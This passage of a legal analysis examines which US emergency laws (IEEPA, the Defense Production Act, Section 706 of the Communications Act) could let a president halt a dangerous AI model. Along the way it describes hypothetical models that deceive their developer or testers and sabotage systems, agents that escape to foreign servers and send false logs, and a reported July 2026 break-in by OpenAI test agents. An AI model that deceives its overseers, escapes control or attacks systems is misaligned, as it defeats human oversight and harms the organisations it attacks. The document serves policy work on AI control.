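*Foreign users.* A customer in Lyon clearly has an interest in her contract and account, so the president could forbid the developer to serve her. The same goes for a French student in Boston, because the condition depends on nationality. But a foreign customer's interest in her own account does not let the government block the account of an American in Ohio. As with the June letter, everyone would lose access only if the developer could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. Bullock and colleagues suggested a milder order of this kind in 2024, which would require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

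If a model runs in a Norwegian company's data center, that company has an interest in the machines and the hosting contract, so an IEEPA order could end the arrangement. The developer could then move the work to servers in Virginia, which would remove this foreign link.

Theft of an AI system's weights by a foreign state would make the threat foreign, but shutting down the original would not affect a stolen copy. A halt would therefore help mainly if officials learned of a planned theft and wanted to secure the weights first. Before the theft, the foreign state would have no interest in the property, so the government would also need one of the other links.

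IEEPA would be even harder to use against a model that deceived its American developer and sabotaged the company's own systems, because no part of the threat would come from abroad. Officials could make a stronger case if foreign hackers were misusing the model. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad in April 2015, and a president might build on that declaration, although IEEPA requires a new one for any new threat.

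This condition may matter less in court than its wording suggests. In the tariff case, the government argued that judges cannot review a declaration of emergency. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020) that courts have generally been highly deferential to very broad uses of IEEPA.

### Messages and information

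IEEPA does not authorize the president to restrict, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The president also may not restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials," whatever the format. The act's examples include films, photographs, artworks and news feeds.

The WeChat order tested these limits even though it did not name users. The Commerce Department told app stores to stop distributing the app and internet companies to stop hosting it or carrying its traffic. The secretary said WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes." A group of users sued, and the San Francisco court blocked the ban on September 19, 2020, the day before it was due to start.

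The judge relied on free speech and did not decide the users' argument that the ban broke the rule on personal communications. She found "serious questions" about whether the government could close the main meeting place of many Chinese speakers in America. She wrote that officials had shown China's activities were a real concern but had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. They also had narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices.

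The TikTok ruling came eight days later and dealt with IEEPA itself. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the federal trial court in Washington granted part of the company's request for an injunction. He concluded that the ban probably exceeded IEEPA because TikTok's users exchange videos and other informational materials. The government argued that it was only regulating business dealings between companies, but the act also rules out indirect restrictions on such materials. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Where the TikTok, WeChat litigation stands* (2020) that both apps were still available that October. Congress passed a separate statute in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok.

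IEEPA's exemption for personal communications does not fit a chatbot very well, because its customers are talking to a machine and many of them pay for the answers. The exemption for information is a bigger obstacle to a halt order. A developer that sends an answer to a user in Lyon exports information in the ordinary sense of the word, and an order aimed at its servers would indirectly restrict that export. The government could reply that Congress meant to protect news and culture, not a service that writes working attack code.

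The government's position is better for the weights themselves. Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear whether the exceptions cover sending weights abroad, but they noted an argument that weights are purely functional because people can't read them. Congress also excluded certain export-controlled items from the protection for information. But in 2018 it repealed the two export-control sections it had cited, and it is uncertain whether today's export controls count in their place.

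IEEPA's protection for information applies only to imports and exports, so it would not cover an order that stopped Americans from using a model within the United States. But the foreign interest in the property, which IEEPA requires, is weakest in that case.

### What the tariff ruling means for a halt order

President Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. His lawyers relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

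A halt order would strain the word "regulate" less, because the act also lists "prohibit." Roberts gave prohibiting transactions as an ordinary use of the act, and he described its nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." A developer with customers abroad fits that description, but its lawyers would argue that the description covers only its foreign business. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of "regulate." After this ruling, a president would have a very hard time charging developers a fee for safety reviews. A plain license requirement would be safer, since the act mentions licenses.

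Roberts also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, an argument that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that it delegated a power of great economic and political significance. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. These three justices would probably be skeptical if a president shut down a model with hundreds of millions of users because a foreign fund held shares in its developer.

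A majority of the justices might not vote to strike the order down. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the tariff case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's main dissent favored an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime, but did not decide whether it applies to other foreign-affairs powers. A president responding to a real foreign threat would have a better case than Trump had.

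A developer ordered to halt an AI system should worry more about how long a court challenge takes than about the legal doctrine. The broadest tariffs dated from April 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, and the final judgment came more than ten months later. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, which kept the tariffs in force until the final judgment (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Supreme Court did not say whether importers would get their money back, an amount estimated in 2025 at more than $200 billion, as Howe (2026) reported in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*. WeChat's users, by contrast, won 44 days after Trump signed the order, before it had any effect. A halted developer's fate would depend largely on whether the courts blocked the order early or left it in force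 during the litigation.

### Foreign models and the supply-chain rules

In May 2019, Trump declared an emergency and issued Executive Order 13873, which concerns technology from "foreign adversaries." The order forbids transactions in information technology and services from companies that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the Commerce Secretary finds, after consulting other departments, that the transactions pose an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security.

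In June 2024 Commerce used the resulting rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its products in the United States. The company had about a month to stop taking new customers and until September 29 to stop sending updates to existing ones. Users needed that time to find a replacement, but the same schedule would be far too slow for a model that was helping people attack power stations.

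A chatbot that a Chinese company runs from servers in China would fit these rules much better than an American model fits IEEPA, because both the threat and the property are foreign. Commerce could order American app stores, cloud companies and resellers to stop dealing with it, but the model would keep running in China. Commerce's authority comes from IEEPA, so the statute's exceptions would also apply. Unlike antivirus software, which carries no conversations or news, a chatbot produces text and pictures, so the company's lawyers would cite the TikTok ruling.

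### A hosted model and agents on foreign machines

For a public model on its American developer's servers, an IEEPA order would work best as a ban on serving foreign nationals, because that would avoid the dispute over what an export is. The developer could still invoke IEEPA's protection for information. As a partial precedent, presidents used an IEEPA emergency to keep the export rules in force after the old export-control statute expired in 2001, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. But Commerce can send an export letter without a presidential declaration or a report to Congress, so officials would probably try that first. IEEPA would be most useful if a court ruled that answering users' questions is not an export.

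IEEPA is more useful when an American firm's agents have spread to machines in Germany and Singapore, because attacks from those machines would come from abroad in the ordinary sense, even though the agents were built by an American company. If the agents run on accounts that foreign customers rent from an American cloud company, the customers have an interest in the accounts and the company is under US jurisdiction. The president could therefore order the company to suspend the accounts at once, including those in its Frankfurt data center, and the company would be protected from its customers' lawsuits.

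Officials would first need to know which accounts to suspend. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, also based on IEEPA, that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could be used in cyberattacks. A year later, Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

A German hosting company with no business in the United States would not have to obey an IEEPA order. The Treasury could threaten to cut it off from American banks, but that pressure would take time to work, and copies of the agents could move to other servers within minutes. Sanctions lists name people, companies and other organizations, so there might be no one to list if nobody was directing the agents. If the agents reached a server owned by a Denver hospital, IEEPA would probably not apply to it, because the hospital and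 its property are American.

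## The Defense Production Act: a power to compel production, used to stop it

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the US president decide which orders companies fill first and who receives scarce goods. It requires no foreign customer, investor or threat, so a president could use it on a model that an American company trains in the United States and does not share outside the company. Export rules and IEEPA are weakest in such cases. But Congress wrote the DPA during the Korean War to get goods produced, so a government that wanted to halt an AI system with it would have to use its power over supply as a power to prohibit.

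### What the president can order

Title I of the act gives the government the power to compel companies, mostly through a single provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511. Officials mainly use it for priority orders. If the Navy orders pumps from a factory with a six-month backlog, a priority rating makes the factory build the Navy's pumps first. The Defense Department rates about 300,000 contracts a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court. The top rating, which the defense secretary or the deputy must approve, takes precedence over every other order, and the company can pass it on to its own suppliers.

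The president can also require a company to accept a contract if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers products the company doesn't normally make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which uses the act after hurricanes, seems to think it does. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

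Allocation is the broadest power. If the president thinks national defense calls for it, he may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he sees fit. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. A saucepan maker could run short of aluminum because aircraft plants needed it, even though the government had not banned making saucepans.

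Presidents have hardly used allocation since. Baker wrote in 2021 that the only later use appeared to be a standby arrangement for civilian aircraft. Rozenshtein also counts steps the Trump and Biden administrations took during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Baker suspects presidents hesitate to rely on the power because its wording is so broad.

The president can't use the act's allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs. An order about one developer's data center would not control the general distribution of anything, so it probably wouldn't need these findings, but nationwide rationing of advanced chips would. However, the Congressional Research Service's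 *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition for any use of Title I, and on that reading even the order to one developer would need them.

A 2012 executive order lets six cabinet secretaries use these powers without the president signing each order. But the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first determine in writing that the program in question is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office behind the June letter to Anthropic, runs most of the priority system.

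### How allocation might stop a model

Neither Baker nor Rozenshtein discusses using allocation to shut a model down. Baker has in mind a government that needs more computing power in a crisis. But government lawyers could argue that the text of the act permits a halt. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and a model can't run without chips and a building to house them. He could therefore assign the chips that run a dangerous model to other work, or let the developer keep them on the condition that they don't run that model.

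Computing power probably falls within the act. Chips are materials and a data center is a facility in any ordinary sense of the words, and a cloud company that rents out computing time provides a service. Baker assumes that officials could direct both chip production and access to cloud computing under Title I. The allocation clause covers facilities whether or not anybody sells access to them, so it could apply to a developer that rents its data center to nobody. That developer could reasonably object to a compelled contract on the ground that it has no supply to direct.

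Whether a halt "promotes the national defense" is a harder question. The act defines national defense to include military and energy programs, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. If AI agents were attacking power stations, stopping them would protect infrastructure on any reading. The case would be less clear if a model had only deceived its testers, because officials would have to predict an attack. The act leaves the judgment largely to the president, though, and a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess him. The developer could argue that the definition is a list of programs, and that switching off a private company's computers isn't a program.

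The argument for using the Act to halt an AI system is weakest where it treats a power to direct supply as a power to forbid. Government lawyers could reply that rationing always forbids something. When aluminum went to bombers, for example, saucepan makers could not use it. In April 2020, FEMA used the Act's allocation power to bar companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The Act's words "to such extent" could cover an allocation of zero, and "upon such conditions" has no obvious limit.

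In both of those examples, however, the government kept goods from one user because another user needed them. A dangerous model involves no such shortage. If officials emptied a data center and left its chips idle, nobody would receive anything, so calling that allocation is a stretch. Congress also included the word "prohibit" in IEEPA, while 50 U.S.C. 4511 has only "require" and "allocate." The justices who wanted clear words from Congress before accepting a tariff power would surely notice that difference.

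The act's history also helps a developer. The original version let the president requisition property, under the procedure that Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome for the steel mills. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. A developer could argue that taking control of its data center to keep it idle amounts to a requisition. If a judge agreed, the order would fall into Jackson's weakest category, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

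An order that moved chips to real defense work would therefore have a fair chance in court, while an order that only left them idle would probably fail. A condition that let the developer use its chips for everything except one model falls somewhere in between. It looks more like rationing because the chips stay in use, but its whole purpose is still to forbid running that model.

### Crowding a model out with a priority order

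Officials could avoid much of this argument if they had a use for the computing power. Suppose a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and the Defense Department wants to check all its software for the holes the model can exploit. The department places a top-rated order for computing power with the cloud company whose servers run the model. The company must fill that order first, and a large enough order would leave no capacity for the model.

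This relies on the best-established part of the act, but it has practical problems. Nothing in the act requires companies to accept less than fair market value, so the government would have to pay a great deal to rent all the machines that serve a popular model. The department would also have to really need the machines, because a judge who learned that it had rented thousands of chips and left them idle would suspect a pretext. The developer could also try to move its model to another cloud company, and officials would need a new order each time.

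A cloud company that obeyed would break its contract with the developer, but the act protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for the resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker thinks this covers broken contracts but not torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that don't depend on a contract. If a hospital relied on the model to read scans and a patient was harmed when the model was switched off, the cloud company might still have to defend a lawsuit. The protection also requires an order, rule or regulation, so a company that switched off a model because an official phoned to ask would not have it. Its lawyers would be wise to ask for the order in writing.

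### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted to expand the use of a model rather than halt it, but the legal dispute concerned the same clause that a halt would depend on.

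Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth's most likely demand was for Claude without the usage restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, since the weights would not change, and that the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses lets him set the terms. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk," but Rozenshtein finds that the broad wording arguably favors the government.

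He also considered a more extreme demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like an order for a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. It might also violate the First Amendment, if a company's choices in training a model count as expression.

A halt would be easier to defend than Hegseth's demand in one respect. It would not require the developer to make anything, so it would not raise the question of new products. If a court accepted that the president's conditions can determine which uses of a model a company must allow, it would be hard to explain why they couldn't also determine which uses it must stop. Companies that would welcome a power to halt a rival's dangerous model might therefore want to consider that the same reading would let the president determine which uses of their own models they must allow.

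Bullock expected a company faced with a formal order to obey under protest, because the act carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth did not need to win in court, as long as the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic change its position. Rozenshtein also found the threat hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, since a DPA order would assume that the military could not do without the company's technology.

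### A model that only its developer uses

When a company runs a new model only for itself, in its own data center, officials may not know there is anything to halt. The most useful part of the DPA may then be its power to gather information.

Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from any person as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act, by subpoena if the person refuses. The Commerce Department mostly uses it to survey industries such as rare earths. In 2023, President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require companies to report on their training of advanced models, the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Some Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That ended the reporting duty but did not change Section 705, so a later president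 could impose a similar duty without a new law.

A company could contest such a demand for information on the grounds that it doesn't serve the act's own purposes. A court might doubt that watching for dangerous models is one of those purposes if the government had no plan to use the act's other powers. When President George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 renewal, he warned that the provision could intrude on business owners in peacetime. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, a trivial amount for a large AI developer, but a judge can also order the company to comply. The answers are normally confidential, which might make a company more willing to give them.

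Suppose the reports alarmed officials and the company refused to stop. A priority order would be awkward because the company doesn't rent out computing power and could reject the order as a request for a service it doesn't provide. The Commerce Department could overrule that rejection, but the company would have a good argument in court. An allocation order would be more direct. The secretary of homeland security would determine in writing that keeping the model off was necessary to protect critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would then order the data center not to train or run that model, but allow all other work. Officials who had prepared the papers could do all this in a day.

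The order would also have to cover the company's use of rented servers, or its engineers could copy the weights to a cloud account and continue there. It probably could not require deleting the weights, since destroying something is not a way of allocating it. The company would sue almost immediately, arguing that the act is for supplying things, and it might well win. Even an order that lasted only until the first hearing could give officials a few days to examine the model, which may be very useful if nobody outside the company has seen it.

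### Could the act protect companies that paused together?

Any AI company may decide by itself to stop training a model. But if three rival companies agreed to stop for six months, even with good motives, they could be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

Section 708 of the DPA allows the president to approve "voluntary agreements" among competitors, which then have a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. FEMA sponsored one in August 2020 so that makers and distributors of masks, vaccines and other medical supplies could coordinate. Before the agreement could take effect, FEMA had to find that it was necessary to help provide for the national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve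 the purpose. The defense covered only activities that FEMA approved.

A joint pause could probably qualify if the president wanted it to, because the same broad definition of national defense applies and the findings Baker describes do not require an agreement to increase production. The main obstacle would be the attorney general's finding that an agreement not to compete is necessary. That would be hard to justify if the companies could get the same safety benefit by sharing test results, or if the government could order each of them to stop. The purpose would also have to be narrow. A pause on training models above a certain capability until the companies had agreed on safety tests would be easier to approve than a general promise to slow down.

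The companies could not arrange this protection themselves, and it would not come quickly. FEMA's pandemic agreement took effect about five months after the national emergency began. A government that took the possibility seriously would approve an agreement in advance, with a plan the companies could activate during a crisis.

Recent practice suggests that a president can make the initial finding easily enough. In a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Hegseth, Trump found that conditions existed that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 uses the same words for its trigger. Trump's finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so a pause in AI training would need a separate one.

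Joining even an approved agreement would be voluntary, so a company that refused could keep training and gain on the others. The antitrust defense applies to American law and would not bind European competition authorities. The agreement would also not restrain a laboratory in China, and competition from that laboratory might make American companies less willing to pause.

### Whether the act is still in force

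Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, but the Congressional Research Service counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The earlier lapse lasted through the entire Gulf War, so a president can't assume the act will be in force when needed.

The act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed at the start of that month. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced the September date with December 11, 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities that the signed law extended. On October 22, Trump used the act to make financial incentives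 available for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). The power to give priority orders and allocate computing power therefore lasts until December 11, unless Congress extends it again.

H.R. 7688, a House bill, would renew the act until 2031 but let the president use Title I's priority powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, and by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. If the bill became law, a president who wanted to halt an AI system through Title I would probably have to declare a national emergency over it first. That extra step would be easy, since the president can make the declaration himself.

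Four provisions of the act do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025): the bar on imposing wage and price controls without Congress's approval, the liability shield, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the government's power to review foreign investments. If the rest lapsed in December, the president could no longer use the act to reassign a developer's chips or demand its records, but several AI companies could still ask him to approve a joint pause.

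## Wartime control of communications under Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations and wire facilities, such as telephone lines, or put them under government control. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it expressly mentions "closing" and has no expiry date. But the president can close wire facilities only during a war or threat of war, and no court appears to have decided whether the computers that run an AI model count as wire facilities.

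### What the president may do, and when

The section appears in the U.S. Code as 47 U.S.C. 606, under the heading "War powers of President." Its four powers have different triggers.

| Power | What must exist first | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers give essential defense messages priority |
| Obstruction | A war in which the United States is engaged | Use the armed forces against people who block communications by force or threats |
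| Radio | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend communications rules, close stations, remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them |
| Wire | A proclaimed war or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to wire facilities |

If criminals attacked hospital computers, the president could proclaim a national emergency and close radio stations, but he could close a cable only during a war or threat of war. In both cases he must also consider the step necessary for national security or defense. According to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in any way that would constrain him.

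The wire clause also does not require a connection between the threat and the facility. A president who proclaimed a threat of war over Taiwan could use that proclamation to close a cable serving an AI developer in Iowa, if he considered that necessary for national security and defense.

The wire powers last until six months after the war or threat ends. Section 706 also lets Congress end them sooner by a vote of both houses without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court rejected that kind of legislative veto in 1983, so this limit probably no longer works.

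The government must pay "just compensation" when it uses or controls private equipment. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75 percent of that amount and can sue for more. Section 706 provides no compensation to an owner whose facility the president only closes. It exempts carriers from liability for giving defense messages priority, but it does not similarly protect a company that closes a facility on the president's orders.

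Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or up to 20 years and $20,000 if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Without that intent, the fine for a company is at most $5,000, so a large AI developer would worry more about its executives going to prison than about the fine.

An executive order already delegates most of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the president must first issue the proclamation himself.

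### From the telephone takeover of 1918 to the Second World War

The power to close radio stations is older than the power to close wire facilities. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the Radio Act of 1912 let the president close a licensed station in time of "war, public peril or disaster." Congress used similar words in 1934, which probably explains why the conditions for closing radio stations are so much looser than those for closing wire facilities.

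Congress at first gave the president power over communications only for a particular war. In July 1918 it authorized Woodrow Wilson to take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems until peace came. Wilson took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country from midnight on July 31 and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. Wilson told the companies to keep operating under their own names with their own staff, and allowed them to continue paying regular dividends.

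Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on the control of radio stations and the priority of messages. He had no such power over wire communications. Eight days later the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), recommended giving him that power. It wrote that the military might need to close or use a line "without any delay whatsoever," and that negotiating with thousands of independent telephone companies would take too long. It also stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general.

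Congress passed the wire clause of Section 706 in January 1942. President Truman revoked the wartime orders in February 1947, and Congress then set July 25, 1947, as the end of the war for the purposes of the section. In 1951 it extended the radio clause to devices that an enemy could use for navigation.

### The argument over an internet "kill switch"

In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president order emergency measures to protect critical infrastructure from a cyberattack. Critics said it would create an internet kill switch. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, worried that the powers would let the government shut down or limit traffic on private systems, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

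Lieberman replied that Section 706 already "arguably" let the president take over or shut down much of the nation's communications systems in an actual or impending attack. In the same statement, which the Senate Homeland Security Committee published as *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, he said his bill would offer a more precise, limited power instead. Supporters went further in *Myth v Reality* (2011), describing the president's authority to close wire facilities as "nearly unchecked."

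Philip Reitinger of the Obama administration's Department of Homeland Security also cited Section 706, telling senators it was an example of existing law that already covered presidential emergency powers, according to Nextgov's *DHS* (2010). Lieberman and Reitinger both had reasons to make the old law sound strong. Lieberman wanted his bill to look modest, and Reitinger wanted Congress to adjust existing laws rather than pass overlapping ones. Neither offered a detailed legal analysis.

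Still, Opderbeck (2013), in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, quotes the report on the bill in which the Senate committee accepted that the president could "shut a network down." The wording of Section 706 supports this, since it lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication," and a fiber-optic cable carrying web traffic is as much a wire facility as a telegraph line was.

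The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organization, objected that Congress had passed the act long before anyone conceived of the internet, and that the administration would not name any other authority it was relying on. It also thought that nobody could turn off the whole internet, although the government could block websites and servers. Section 706 does not let the president rewrite communications rules in ways that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that makes them, could not. That limit does not apply to closing a facility, so it would not help a company whose cable he ordered shut.

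After Egypt's government cut off internet service in January 2011, the three senators reintroduced their bill the next month with a clause barring any federal official from shutting down the internet, even under Section 706. Collins called the old law "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology," in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011). The bill got a hearing in May and then died, according to LegiScan's *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011* (2011). Even if it had passed, a ban on shutting down "the Internet" might not have stopped a president from closing one company's lines.

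Later proposals would have narrowed the power. Representative Anna Eshoo's bill would have required an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, the least restrictive means, and notice to congressional leaders no later than 12 hours after the president acted, according to the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues also introduced an amendment, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies?* Neither proposal became law, and the U.S. Code current in April 2026 lists no change to the section since Congress renumbered it in 1984. Matthew Conaty, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies the section, told GBH in *How a century-old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025) that he knew of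 nobody else pressing for reform.

No president appears to have issued an order claiming that Section 706 covers the internet or AI. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, said that nobody had directly applied the section to the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. When an interviewer asked Trump in April 2026 whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be," according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). His answer sounds more like a wish for such a power than a claim that he already has it. The writer David Frum warned on a podcast that Trump "could take over the internet," according to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026).

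### Is a data center a wire facility?

The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission," such as those that receive, forward and deliver messages.

When someone in Denver types a question to a chatbot, the question reaches the data center by fiber and the answer returns the same way. The routers and switches that handle this traffic are clearly wire facilities. Government lawyers could argue that the servers running the model are too, because they receive the question and deliver the answer.

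The developer would reply that nearly all of the servers' work is calculation, so the transmission is incidental to the computing. If every machine that receives data by cable were a wire facility, a threat of war would let the president shut down every office computer in the country. Congress is unlikely to have meant that in 1942, and the three justices who wanted clear statutory language for a tariff power would probably want it here too. The developer has the better argument about the servers.

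A cloud platform's rented computers raise the same dispute as any other server, but its long-distance fiber lines are wire facilities, and Section 706 covers them even though the company isn't a telephone carrier. In 1941 the House committee gave as one reason for the new power that companies in other businesses owned thousands of miles of wire. The section is harder to apply to a model's programming interface, the software through which other programs send it requests. The president may close a "facility or station," so he would have to order the closing of equipment behind the interface.

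Officials might be able to halt an AI system without showing that Section 706 covers servers. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that AI data centers depend on fiber networks to move data in and out. If the president closed the lines into a building, a public model that ran only there would go offline for everyone, along with whatever else the building hosted. If the developer ran the model on servers in several states, officials would have to close the lines to all of them.

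Closing a company's outside lines would not stop it from training a model inside its own data center. Government lawyers might argue that the data center is itself a wire station, since the cables connecting its chips also carry signals. A judge would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would also make any office with a computer network a wire station.

### Mobile networks and satellite links

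The act's wording fits cell towers and satellite ground stations much better than servers, because they transmit by radio. A proclaimed national emergency would be enough for the president to close them if he thought national security required it. The 1951 addition on navigation devices does not extend this power to computers, because it covers only devices that could be used for navigation from more than five miles away.

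Closing radio stations would do little to halt a model in an ordinary data center. Phone users away from Wi-Fi would lose the chatbot, along with calls and messages, but anyone on a wired connection could keep using it. The radio power would matter more for a remote data center that relied on a satellite link, or for AI agents controlling drones. A president who could not honestly proclaim a threat of war might still be tempted to use the radio power because its legal trigger is easier to meet.

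### Agents running on other people's machines

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). During those four days, a president might reasonably have suspected a foreign government. Section 706 lets the president decide whether a threat of war exists, so he could have proclaimed one before anyone knew that the attack came from an American company's test.

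The claim of a threat of war would have been hard to maintain once it was known that the agents had escaped from an American company. Such agents are not a foreign army, although they could create a threat of war by attacking another country's power grid. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, worried that a president might invent such a threat. In Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, he imagined Trump announcing new evidence of foreign interference in an election to justify restricting the internet.

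If the trigger were met, the power to control a carrier would be more useful than the power to close it. A Justice Department opinion on the radio clause concluded that the president could control a station to block particular messages from leaving the country, without taking over every station. The wire clause has the same "use or control" wording, so by the same reasoning a government department could take charge of a carrier's network and block traffic to and from the servers where agents were running, while leaving other customers connected.

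Officials would first have to find those servers. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and say this is manageable if the system has reached only a few data centers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a harder case, in which an agent runs in a rented data center, breaks into a few hundred organizations and sends its owner false logs. They warn that cutting off the agent would require reaching many private companies, including network providers and the exchanges where networks meet, and that missing one path could leave it connected. They call the legal authorities for cutting it off "ill-suited, untested, or both."

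If officials could not find the servers, they might consider cutting whole networks. The wire clause covers undersea cables, since the House committee wrote that "wire" included cables. Closing the cables to Europe and Asia would make it harder for agents in Germany or Singapore to reach American targets, but it would also interrupt bank transfers, phone calls and company systems that depend on servers abroad. Shutting down domestic carriers would be worse, because hospitals, emergency services and the engineers trying to remove the agents use the same networks.

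Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, concludes that such a shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread and coordination but would severely disrupt essential services. He thinks it is unlikely to be fully effective because the internet has many alternative routes and extends around the world. Agents already on American machines could also resume communicating as soon as carriers reconnected them.

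## Warrants, injunctions and powers over electricity in the United States

Closing a cable or a carrier's network cuts off everyone who depends on it. Other American officials can act more precisely, and without the developer's agreement. A judge can let the FBI enter other people's computers or order a company to stop what it is doing. Energy officials can redirect electricity, and a governor can take over private property in a disaster. Of these powers, only the FBI's court-approved entry into computers has a long record of use against dangerous software.

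### How the FBI removes software from strangers' computers

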